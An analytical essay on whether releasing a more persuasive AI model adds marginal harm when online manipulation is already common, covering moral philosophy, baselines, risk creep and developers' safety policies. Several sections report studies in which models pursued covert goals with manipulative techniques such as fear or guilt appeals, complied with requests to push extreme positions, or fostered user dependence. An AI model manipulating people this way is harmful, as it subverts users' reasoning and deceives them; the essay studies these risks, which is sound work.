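# Judging the marginal harm of releasing persuasive AI when online manipulation is already plentiful

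## The argument that one more release makes no difference

Persuasive AI models are language models that can change what people believe or do, through conversation or the messages they write. Developers and regulators often judge the danger of releasing one by its marginal harm, which is the harm that occurs with the release minus the harm that would occur without it. On an internet already full of scams, propaganda and rival chatbots, that difference can look tiny. According to the no-difference argument, an act counts little or nothing against whoever does it if the harm would happen anyway.

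Suppose a developer is about to release a model slightly more persuasive than any now available. The developer sells access and keeps the model's parameters private. It expects that about three months later someone else will publish a comparable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It knows that some customers will use its model for fraud or covert political campaigns. Its managers tell themselves that those campaigns would run anyway.

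Three months is a realistic delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of leading open-weight models and found when a public closed model had first reached each one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, and five prominent open releases had been 64 to 175 days behind when they came out. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates use indices of general ability, so the developer is extrapolating to persuasion.

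### The premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

- Factual premise: the harm would occur anyway, whether or not the developer releases its model.
- Moral premise: an agent answers only for the difference its act makes.
- Conclusion: the harm counts little or nothing against the release.

Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to give up one of the premises, or at least weaken it.

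Some AI companies have included similar reasoning in their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to release decisions, stating that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also cautions that a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm will follow downstream.

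The moral premise is more plausible than its use as an excuse suggests. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a rescuer who can save either J's life or K's arm. If this rescuer does not save J, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can help K. Parfit argues that the rescuer should save K's arm, because only that choice leaves anyone better off. He defends the principle that an act harms people only if they suffer more harm as a result. Donors reason the same way when they ask what a charity would achieve without their money.

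But the premise excuses a great deal. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay on this excuse, considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons because someone else would take it otherwise. Glover observes that if the excuse works there, it works almost anywhere, since somebody will always be willing to be a hired killer or to oversee a gas chamber. Few people will accept that, yet Glover thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, raises the same difficulty for consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. On that view an act is wrong only if it makes a difference, so no single contribution to a harm that many people produce together seems to count as wrong.

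### Replacement and flat response

The factual premise needs support, and a developer can offer two different kinds. Both amount to a claim of saturation, meaning that one more unit of supply adds little or no harm.

Saturation can mean replacement, where someone else supplies the same capability or soon would. A fraudster whom the developer turns away signs up with a rival. It can also mean flat response, where additional persuasive material no longer moves people. In that case the fraudster gets the better model and sends the messages, but the recipients delete them along with the dozens of similar ones they get every week.

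Replacement and flat response can each hold without the other. If every customer can get an equally good model elsewhere, but audiences still respond to each new campaign, there is replacement without flat response. One developer's refusal to release then changes nothing, although a refusal by all developers together would prevent a lot of harm. If the developer is years ahead of its rivals, but the audience is so inundated that better messages have no effect, there is flat response without replacement, and even a joint refusal would prevent nothing.

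The developer in the example therefore has to choose which argument to rely on. Its model is slightly more persuasive than its competitors. The models already on sale can't replace that extra persuasiveness, which is new until the open-weight model arrives. If flat response were true, it would apply to the extra persuasiveness too.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, leans towards a flat response, in which another release adds no harm. Simon argues that being persuasive is easy but getting people's attention is hard, and that such bottlenecks will limit what persuasive models can achieve. This is a weaker claim than a flat response, because a bottleneck can keep total influence low while each additional campaign still adds to it. A developer who wants to say that its release adds nothing needs evidence that harm has stopped growing, not just that harm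 is modest.

Williams and colleagues point out that, for misuse, one model can replace another only if people with bad intentions know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that such people always know which model is riskiest or can always switch to it easily, and they think it unlikely that two models together offer nothing beyond what either offers alone. An open-weight model takes hardware and some skill to run, so a small-time swindler may well use the developer's polished service and never try the free alternative.

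Even if a similar model would come out three months later, releasing one now also adds the harm done in those three months, and an election may fall within them.

The open-weight developer also chooses whether to release the replacement, and it can defend that choice by pointing to this release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

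### Overdetermination and pre-emption

When replacement is complete, the harm may be overdetermined, meaning that several acts are each enough to cause it without the others. In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. If either had not fired, the victim would still have died. By the difference test, neither has harmed the victim, and if only the effect of each single act matters, neither has acted wrongly, a conclusion Parfit calls absurd.

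Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker. They write that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the companies liable.

Pre-emption occurs when one act causes a harm that another act would otherwise have caused. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job in chemical-weapons research. He thinks nobody should do such work, but another scientist will take the job if he refuses. George's research may have large effects, but someone would do it without him. Considering probabilities doesn't change this. Venkatesh argues that if the replacement is certain, George's acceptance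 does not make the research any more likely, so the expected difference is zero.

Glover answers the weapons scientist by pointing to the side effects of refusing. Someone who refuses can do useful work instead, and a refusal on principle may shift opinion among colleagues. Glover concedes that these effects can be negligible for an obscure scientist with a family to feed. A company with the most persuasive model on the market would find it harder to argue that its refusal would go unnoticed.

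The example release involves both overdetermination and pre-emption. The harm is overdetermined where a campaign could succeed equally well with the models already on sale. The extra persuasiveness looks more like pre-emption, since the release brings about now what the open-weight model would bring about in three months. But the parallel with George is imperfect. By taking the only post in the laboratory, George keeps out a keener scientist, and he might hope to do less damage than that scientist would have done. The developer can't hope to limit the damage in this way, because the open-weight model will still arrive on schedule and do its own damage alongside the developer's model.

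When one person holds back, others rarely make up the whole difference. Venkatesh discusses carbon emissions, where one person's restraint may free up fuel or permits for others. Cutting a tonne then lowers the total by less than a tonne, but probably by more than nothing, and slowing emissions may itself reduce harm. Similarly, a release that only makes a capability available sooner may still add to harm.

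### What kind of influence, and on whom

A model that changes opinions more does not necessarily do more harm. In the broad sense, persuasion is changing beliefs or conduct through any communication. Simon uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes AI that relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning from AI that takes advantage of biases or misrepresents information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A developer that knows only that its model changes opinions more does not yet know how much of the gain comes from better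 arguments.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert a person's capacity to reason, and the study holds that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt changes the person's beliefs or conduct, and whether the change is bad for that person. Flat response is a claim only about outcomes. If a million people receive manipulative messages and none are influenced, there is no outcome harm, but anyone who accepts the idea of process harm will count a million instances of it.

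It also matters who is doing the manipulating. In misuse, a customer uses the model to manipulate other people, as when a criminal uses it to persuade victims to make harmful decisions. In other cases, the model manipulates its own users. The *International AI Safety Report* cites products, including some AI companions, that developers have optimised for engagement and that can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs.

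The argument that people would simply use another model is a far better defence against concerns about misuse than against concerns about harm to a model's own users. A determined propagandist will look for a tool and probably find one, but people who want help with a letter or some company in the evening are not looking for manipulation and will not seek it elsewhere if this model lacks it. Williams and colleagues argue that harm from bad health advice and damage to mental health increase as more people use risky models. The developer could still reply that its users would otherwise be talking to something equally manipulative, but it would have to show this about its actual users.

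Experiments can roughly separate misuse from a model's own tendency to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with participants about public policy. When they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. The rate was 8.8% when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The first condition resembles misuse, and the second is closer to the model's own tendency, although the experimenters had still given it a hidden agenda, which an ordinary chatbot may not have.

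### The arithmetic of a flattening curve

Saturation comes in degrees, and a simple curve shows what is at stake. Suppose that all models are equally persuasive and that the total harm after n of them is

M(1 − 0.5^n)

where M is the ceiling, the level that total harm approaches as models multiply. Each new model adds half of whatever harm was still to come, so the nth adds M × 0.5^n.

| Models released | Total harm (% of M) | Added by the latest model (% of M) | Equal share for each model (% of M) |
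|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 10 |

The tenth model adds about 0.1% of M. Dividing the total equally among the ten models would instead assign each about 10%, a hundred times as much. Either replacement or flat response could produce this curve, and the formula doesn't identify the cause.

The models are equal, so "tenth" describes only when a model was released. Once all ten are on the market, withdrawing any one, including the first, lowers the total harm by the same 0.1% of M. Each developer can then truthfully say that its model adds 0.1% of M. Those ten figures sum to about 1% of M, but the ten models together cause harm equal to 99.9% of M.

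The 0.5 is an assumption, and the marginal figure is very sensitive to it. With 0.8 instead, each new model adds a fifth of the remaining harm, and the tenth adds about 2.7% of M rather than 0.1%. The equal share only falls from 10% to 8.9%. The marginal figure also depends on the baseline, the state of the world to which the release is compared. If the baseline excludes the nine earlier models, the tenth adds 50% of M, using the original 0.5.

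Even 0.1% of a large harm can still be large. If M stood for ten million fraud victims a year, the tenth model would account for nearly 10,000 of them. Glover calls the mistake of overlooking them an illusion of context, in which a difference that would matter enormously by itself seems trivial beside the whole problem.

A defender and a critic of the release could agree on the curve and on every number in the table, but still disagree morally about whether the tenth developer should answer for the 0.1%, the 10%, or neither. The critic might also say that a developer who knowingly sells to fraudsters is at fault whatever the numbers are.

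## What a release is compared with

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes an experiment with 610 participants that tested how well the model could manipulate people. Some participants talked with a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google measured how far opinions moved, and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures the chatbot had a significantly larger effect than the flashcards, but Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

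The new model makes manipulation more effective than a set of flashcards does, but the experiment could not detect any added effect over the previous model. Marginal harm is the difference between the harm with the release and the harm at the baseline, so the estimate depends on which baseline is chosen.

Some invented figures show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose online fraud would have 1 million victims a year without modern AI, and has 1.3 million with the models now on sale. Releasing the developer's slightly more persuasive model would raise that to 1.32 million. If it were the only AI model in the world, the figure would be 1.25 million. Suppose also that the open-weight model due in three months can fully replace the developer's, so that from then on fraud would have victims at a rate of 1.32 million a year with or without the developer's release.

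| Baseline | First-year victims without the release | First-year victims with it | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | 250,000 |
| Models now on sale | 1,300,000 | 1,320,000 | 20,000 |
| Models now on sale, joined by the open-weight model after three months | 1,315,000 | 1,320,000 | 5,000 |

The largest figure is fifty times the smallest, even though all the figures are for the same model. Comparing the model with a world without AI measures how dangerous it is in itself. A developer who wants to know what its decision changes needs the 5,000 figure, as does anyone arguing that the release makes no difference. That figure is also the hardest to establish because it depends on a forecast of what another company will do.

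### The framework for open models

Researchers and companies usually speak of marginal risk, which applies the same subtraction to how likely and how severe a harm is. For open-weight models, the approach goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper sets out a six-step framework for assessing how much open models add to deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow.

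1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone fraudster and a state-sponsored influence operation have different resources and need separate treatment.
2. Establish the existing risk. Phishing and disinformation were common before open models, and the analyst has to say how common.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
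4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that already exists. Email filters that catch phishing messages work whether a person or a machine wrote them.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new. Defences change in response to threats, and the same models may help, for instance by detecting disinformation.
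6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how capable or cheap the models will become.

Kapoor and colleagues then used these steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The studies of disinformation and of spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one target) both lacked an account of existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that open models increase the risk. A developer can't cite these gaps as evidence that its release is harmless, because an incomplete study doesn't rule out an increase either.

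They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images faked without the subject's consent. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but open models let people without any skill make them of specific individuals, and good defences looked hard to find.

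The low estimate applied to the models of early 2024. By November 2025, Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in one of its cybersecurity tests, enough to cross the company's early-warning level. Gemini 3 Pro is a closed model, but open models follow within months. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date quickly, and the same could happen to a reassuring estimate for persuasion.

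Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. But it does allow hypothetical baselines, such as comparing an open release with a more restricted one. The developer in the example has been comparing release with no release, but it could also release the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, or wait until it has better fraud detection. If identity checks would spare 3,000 of those 5,000 extra victims, releasing without the checks harms 3,000 more people than releasing with them, whatever rivals do.

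### Baselines with and without modern AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They worry that with post-AI baselines, every model can look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

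Modellers can build a pre-AI baseline from historical data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a risk scenario without language models, using base rates, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. This is feasible for fraud, because police forces and banks counted victims long before chatbots existed. It works less well for covert political influence, because the successful campaigns may be missing from the records.

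Developers and evaluators also use several narrower baselines.

- Human performance. An evaluator asks whether the model does a task better than people do. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that such comparisons are often too loose to be meaningful. With persuasion a lot depends on which people: a model might beat the average internet user and lose to an experienced con artist. Even a model that only equals the con artist could add a lot of harm, since it can hold thousands of conversations at once.
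- The developer's previous model. This isolates what is new, as in Google's experiment, but it takes for granted that the previous model was acceptable.
- A rival's model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, treats the added risk of a release as probably low if similarly capable public models have few safeguards.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most safety frameworks compare new models with the current state of the art and warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

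It also matters whether anyone could withdraw the baseline models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly shut off a closed model, whereas nobody can effectively recall open weights. In the example, the developer can therefore treat the open-weight model, once published, as a permanent part of its baseline, but the open-weight company can't assume that the developer's model will stay available. If the developer withdrew its model after a year because of a fraud scandal, the open-weight model would still be in use, and all the harm it did from then on would be additional to what would have happened if only the closed model had been released.

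### When a rival's model cancels the harm

Williams and colleagues set three conditions for one model to replace another: users know about both, can switch easily and gain nothing from combining them. They doubt that any of these conditions is met, but they had in mind cases like a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon. Online manipulation is different enough that each condition needs checking again.

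The awareness condition is probably easier to meet for manipulation than for weapons. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a persuasive message and judge the result, and some of the research is public. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would try to talk users into harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the testers needed no tricks to get past its safeguards. A propagandist could learn from these results which model to try. Willingness to persuade is different from skill at it, however, and Williams and colleagues note that bad actors may choose a better-known model over a more dangerous one. If the developer in the example is a household name, many fraudsters will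 try its model first and look no further if it works.

A fraudster who only needs text can paste the same instructions into another chatbot in a minute. Running an open-weight model at home is harder, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people can also run such models through cloud services and specialised hosting platforms, which removes much of the difficulty. Switching is harder for an organised operation that has connected one company's model to its messaging accounts, payment systems and lists of targets. It would probably switch if it had to, but it would lose time, and it might not bother for a small gain in persuasiveness.

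The third condition seems least likely to hold for manipulation. A fraudster could use the developer's polished model to write a credible investment newsletter, which safeguards are unlikely to block, and use an unrestricted open model for the threats and false promises. Someone running hundreds of fake accounts might also want several models, because accounts that all write alike are easier to spot. In both cases the second model helps even though the first is already available.

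The release could add harm even if all three conditions hold, because Williams and colleagues state them for equally capable models. For the first three months, no rival's model is as capable as the developer's.

The developer also has to find out whether a rival's model is equivalent, which requires knowing how capable it is and how good its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have this information. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and their public statements may exaggerate what a model can do. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for example, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the capability level that called for stronger protections. Persuasive ability is even harder to assess, because a proper test takes hundreds of human participants and the developer can't run one on an open-weight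 model that nobody has published yet.

### Harm that grows with the number of users

The three conditions have no bearing on harm to a model's own users. Williams and colleagues expect that harm to grow with the number of people exposed.

Suppose a developer and its rival each run a chatbot with ten million users. The rival's chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year through emotional manipulation, or 1,000 people. The developer has better safeguards, so its chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000, or 100 people. If the developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises from 1,100 to 2,000. The change seriously harms 900 more people a year, even though an equally harmful product was already available.

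The rival's product matters only to the extent that the developer takes users from it. Suppose a new model attracts four million users, three million from the rival and one million who had not used a chatbot before. If both models harm one in 10,000 users a year, the new model harms 400 people a year. About 300 of them would have come to similar harm with the rival, so the marginal harm is about 100 people a year. To use the no-difference argument here, a developer would need to know where its users came from, which it can't learn by comparing the two models' capabilities.

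### A moving baseline

If the baseline is the best model already available, it moves with every release. Suppose the industry accepts any model that is at most 5% riskier than the one before. If ten models in a row use the whole allowance, the tenth is 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times as risky as the starting point, even though every release followed the rule. A fixed baseline with a tolerance of 20% would have ruled out the fourth release, which is 21.6% riskier than the starting point.

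Statistical testing makes this drift harder to see. Suppose that 30% of people donate after talking to one model and 31.5% after talking to the next, which is a 5% improvement. To detect that difference reliably, an experimenter would need about 15,000 people in each group. A study the size of Google's would usually report no significant change, and could go on doing so for ten models in a row. Google's flashcards guard against this, since they stay the same from one model to the next and a comparison with them would eventually show the accumulated gain. (In the same tests Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, so on the process view of harm there was already an increase.)

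Several works on baselines describe the same drift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this drift "risk creep". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that a lack of shared baselines across companies may make it worse and create a false sense of safety.

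In *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Krueger points out that a developer can always pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps. The 63% increase takes ten steps of 5%, or fifty steps of slightly less than 1%. A developer who releases five times as often can therefore reach the same increase in the same time, with every step looking negligible. The number of developers matters too. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

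A moving baseline drifts upwards, however, only if each new system is allowed to add a little risk. Under a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as an older use of marginal risk. Because it permits no increase over what already exists, each new railway can only hold the standard steady or improve it.

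The 5% is illustrative and refers to each model's risk, not to the total harm people suffer. If audiences had stopped responding, models could be rated more and more persuasive without fooling any more people. The calculation shows that small permitted increases can add up, but experiments are needed to tell whether they have in persuasion.

### The race to the bottom

Gradual drift can happen without bad faith or much competition, but a race to the bottom can happen much faster. Williams and colleagues observe that if companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible one sets the baseline for everybody. Once one company drops its safeguards, the others find that doing the same would add little risk, and several may do so at once to avoid a commercial disadvantage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes similar pressure when one company adopts weaker or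 less verifiable conditions for triggering its safety measures.

Some policies try to prevent this by requiring a company to remain more protective than the rival it is responding to. The company can still weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than the rival's. If a careless company then loosens its safeguards again, everyone else may follow.

The race is a problem for the no-difference argument because it makes the baseline depend partly on the release. In the fraud table, the open-weight model arrived after three months whatever the developer did. But suppose the developer's release leads two other companies to drop their fraud checks, and this costs another 30,000 people their savings. The release then adds 35,000 victims rather than 5,000. A developer that counts only the harm its own customers cause will miss most of them.

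Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison works for accidents, where each airline's crashes add to the total. It fits misuse less well, because a fraudster whom one AI company turns away may reach the same victim through another company's AI.

A fixed baseline also faces serious objections. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a baseline fixed in, say, 2023 could hold back developers who respect it while others carry on with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. A fixed baseline also does not adjust for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. If fraud doubled because criminals had found a new way to move money, a comparison with 2023 would wrongly count that increase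 against the next model.

### Three developers

Krueger's post also contains a simpler objection to marginal reasoning. There are only three to ten developers at the frontier, so the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is intolerable.

A commenter replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Any such system has a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is then 90% of the chance that at least one developer succeeds.

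- With one developer: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- With two: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4%
- With three: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total risk of 89.28%. The risk follows the flattening curve from the previous section, but with a ceiling of 90% and a factor of 0.2 instead of 0.5. As before, the risk would fall by only 2.88 points if any one of the three withdrew, although it would fall to zero if all three did. The commenter accepted that the calculation leaves out possible coordination and the greater likelihood that somebody defects when there are more parties.

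Krueger conceded that dividing the total risk by the number of developers was too naive, but noted that it becomes more accurate when the risk is smaller. For example, if each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 2.97% and the third developer adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third. Small risks hardly overlap, so each developer adds nearly its full share. Krueger also pointed out that the risks may be correlated because developers use similar technology, in which case the third developer adds less than this calculation gives. But an extra competitor may also push the others to take more risks, in which case it adds more.

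Some harms from persuasive AI resemble the 80% case and others the 1% case. Somebody will almost certainly use AI for fraud this year whatever any single developer does, but one more developer can still affect how much fraud there is. Someone using AI to reverse the result of a particular local election is much less likely. If each model had a small, independent chance of leading to that, each release would raise the overall probability by nearly the full amount of that chance, and the existence of other models would not excuse it.

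### What marginal reasoning is good for

Marginal reasoning can still be sound, and it's often the only kind available. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. These organisations often can't measure the error rate of either, because the outcomes take years to appear or cost too much to check, but they may still be able to compare the two. Similarly, nobody knows how many votes or savings accounts online manipulation affects in total, but an experimenter can measure whether one model changes more minds than another.

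Marginal reasoning also directs effort to where it changes outcomes. Suppose the developer's safety team could spend the year either stopping the model from writing generic spam or looking for the few customers who use its extra persuasiveness to groom pensioners over weeks of conversation. Any free model will write spam, and most filters will catch it, but no other product is yet as good at this kind of grooming. A team that looked only at absolute harm might still choose to work on spam because there is so much of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same logic to open models, reserving the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for releases that exceed what closed models can already do.

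The marginal harm of a release has to be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks would do far more harm than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks. By the same reasoning, a model that makes a very common fraud 1% more successful can do more damage than a model that doubles the success of a rare fraud.

A safety team can use a marginal comparison to decide what to work on first, moving on to a more urgent problem if the score is low. But a company that uses the same comparison to decide whether to release treats a low score as permission, without having to consider whether the total risk has become too high. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer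 whose own withdrawal would barely change the total cannot achieve that reduction alone, so it would take an agreement among developers or a regulator with authority over all of them.

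## What developers' safety policies say about persuasion and rivals' models

For sixteen months, OpenAI had a rule under which a model could be too persuasive to release. It dropped that rule in April 2025, and in the same document set out when it could weaken its own safeguards in response to a rival's release. Critics attacked both changes as a retreat from safety, but only the clause on rivals openly relies on the no-difference argument.

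### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks the company would track, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and would deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

The grade for persuasion depended on what kind of human persuasion the model could match. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own standard at almost no cost.

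| Grade | What the model's persuasion matches | OpenAI's reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are very common and have little impact, so mass production makes a negligible difference |
| Medium | Typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | The effect resembles hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would help scams and political campaigns |
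| High | A "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | The model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

The low grade rests on a saturation argument, which combines replacement (bad articles are everywhere) with something close to flat response (hardly anyone is moved by them). OpenAI reasoned differently at the medium grade, where it treated mass-producing op-eds and conversations at low cost as a danger, even though these are common too. So it considered additional supply harmless only if the material was ineffective as well as plentiful. Even the low grade may understate the risk from volume, since an article that sways one reader in 10,000 still sways 10,000 people if it reaches 100 million.

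These grades compare a model with human persuaders, so a rival's release could not turn a high score into a medium one. They would still have let the developer in the example go ahead. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium, and a slightly more persuasive model would probably be medium too. A developer could make many slight improvements before a model went from being as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed to being as persuasive as a country-wide change agent. The high grade would eventually have stopped the series if somebody could tell when a model had reached it, but OpenAI itself called its grades speculative.

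### The deep research model

Persuasion risk once affected how OpenAI released a model. The company offered deep research, a model that searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT but kept it out of its API, the interface through which other companies build a model into their software. In the model's system card, or safety report, published in February 2025, OpenAI explained that it was still reconsidering its approach to persuasion.

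OpenAI's decision to keep deep research out of its API was stricter than its own rule required, since it had rated the model medium for persuasion and the rule allowed it to deploy models with that rating. It also doubted that such a slow and expensive model would suit mass disinformation. The decision makes sense as a restriction on scale, because someone using ChatGPT has to conduct each conversation manually, while a customer with API access can connect the model to a thousand fake accounts.

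OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in June, when it made deep research models available through the API.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI narrowed the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

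1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model in which severe harm results.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those actors or at that cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
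5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Instead of tracking these risks, it would rely on its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on standards and state laws for tracing where digital content comes from.

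It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Failing one is enough, so it's worth trying each of them.

Persuasion seems a plausible route to severe harm. In 2023 OpenAI described how a very persuasive model could interfere with elections or help someone control a state. Fraud is a more mundane way persuasion could cause large economic losses.

Persuasion less clearly meets the measurability criterion, which requires tests that track the potential for severe harm. Experimenters can measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions or whether it gets them to donate, and OpenAI had tested its own models closely enough to grade them. But a shift of a few points on an opinion scale is far from a harm as severe as a stolen election.

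The severity criterion excludes most of the harm in the example. If the average fraud victim loses $2,000, it would take 100 million victims to reach $200 billion in damage. Compared with the models now on sale, the developer's release adds 20,000 victims, who lose $40 million. Even the 300,000 extra victims that the invented figures attribute to all the models now on sale lose only $600 million a year in total.

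Harm to a model's own users could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm more easily. If a chatbot had a billion users and its emotional manipulation led to the death or grave injury of one in 500,000, 2,000 people would be killed or gravely injured. A model at the old critical grade would also qualify, because the ability to talk almost anyone into anything can do enormous damage. Political harm is harder to fit into the definition. If a covert campaign reversed a national election but nobody died or lost money, the harm would not count as severe, however serious it was for democracy.

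Under the net-new criterion, the no-difference argument cannot rest on a rival's current model, because the criterion compares outcomes with what was possible using 2021 tools, a pre-AI baseline. Online manipulation was already plentiful in 2021, but whether persuasion meets the criterion depends on how the analyst describes the outcome, including its scale, actors and cost. A large propaganda campaign run by a state is not net new, since states could do that in 2021. A lone fraudster holding 10,000 tailored conversations for a few hundred dollars probably is.

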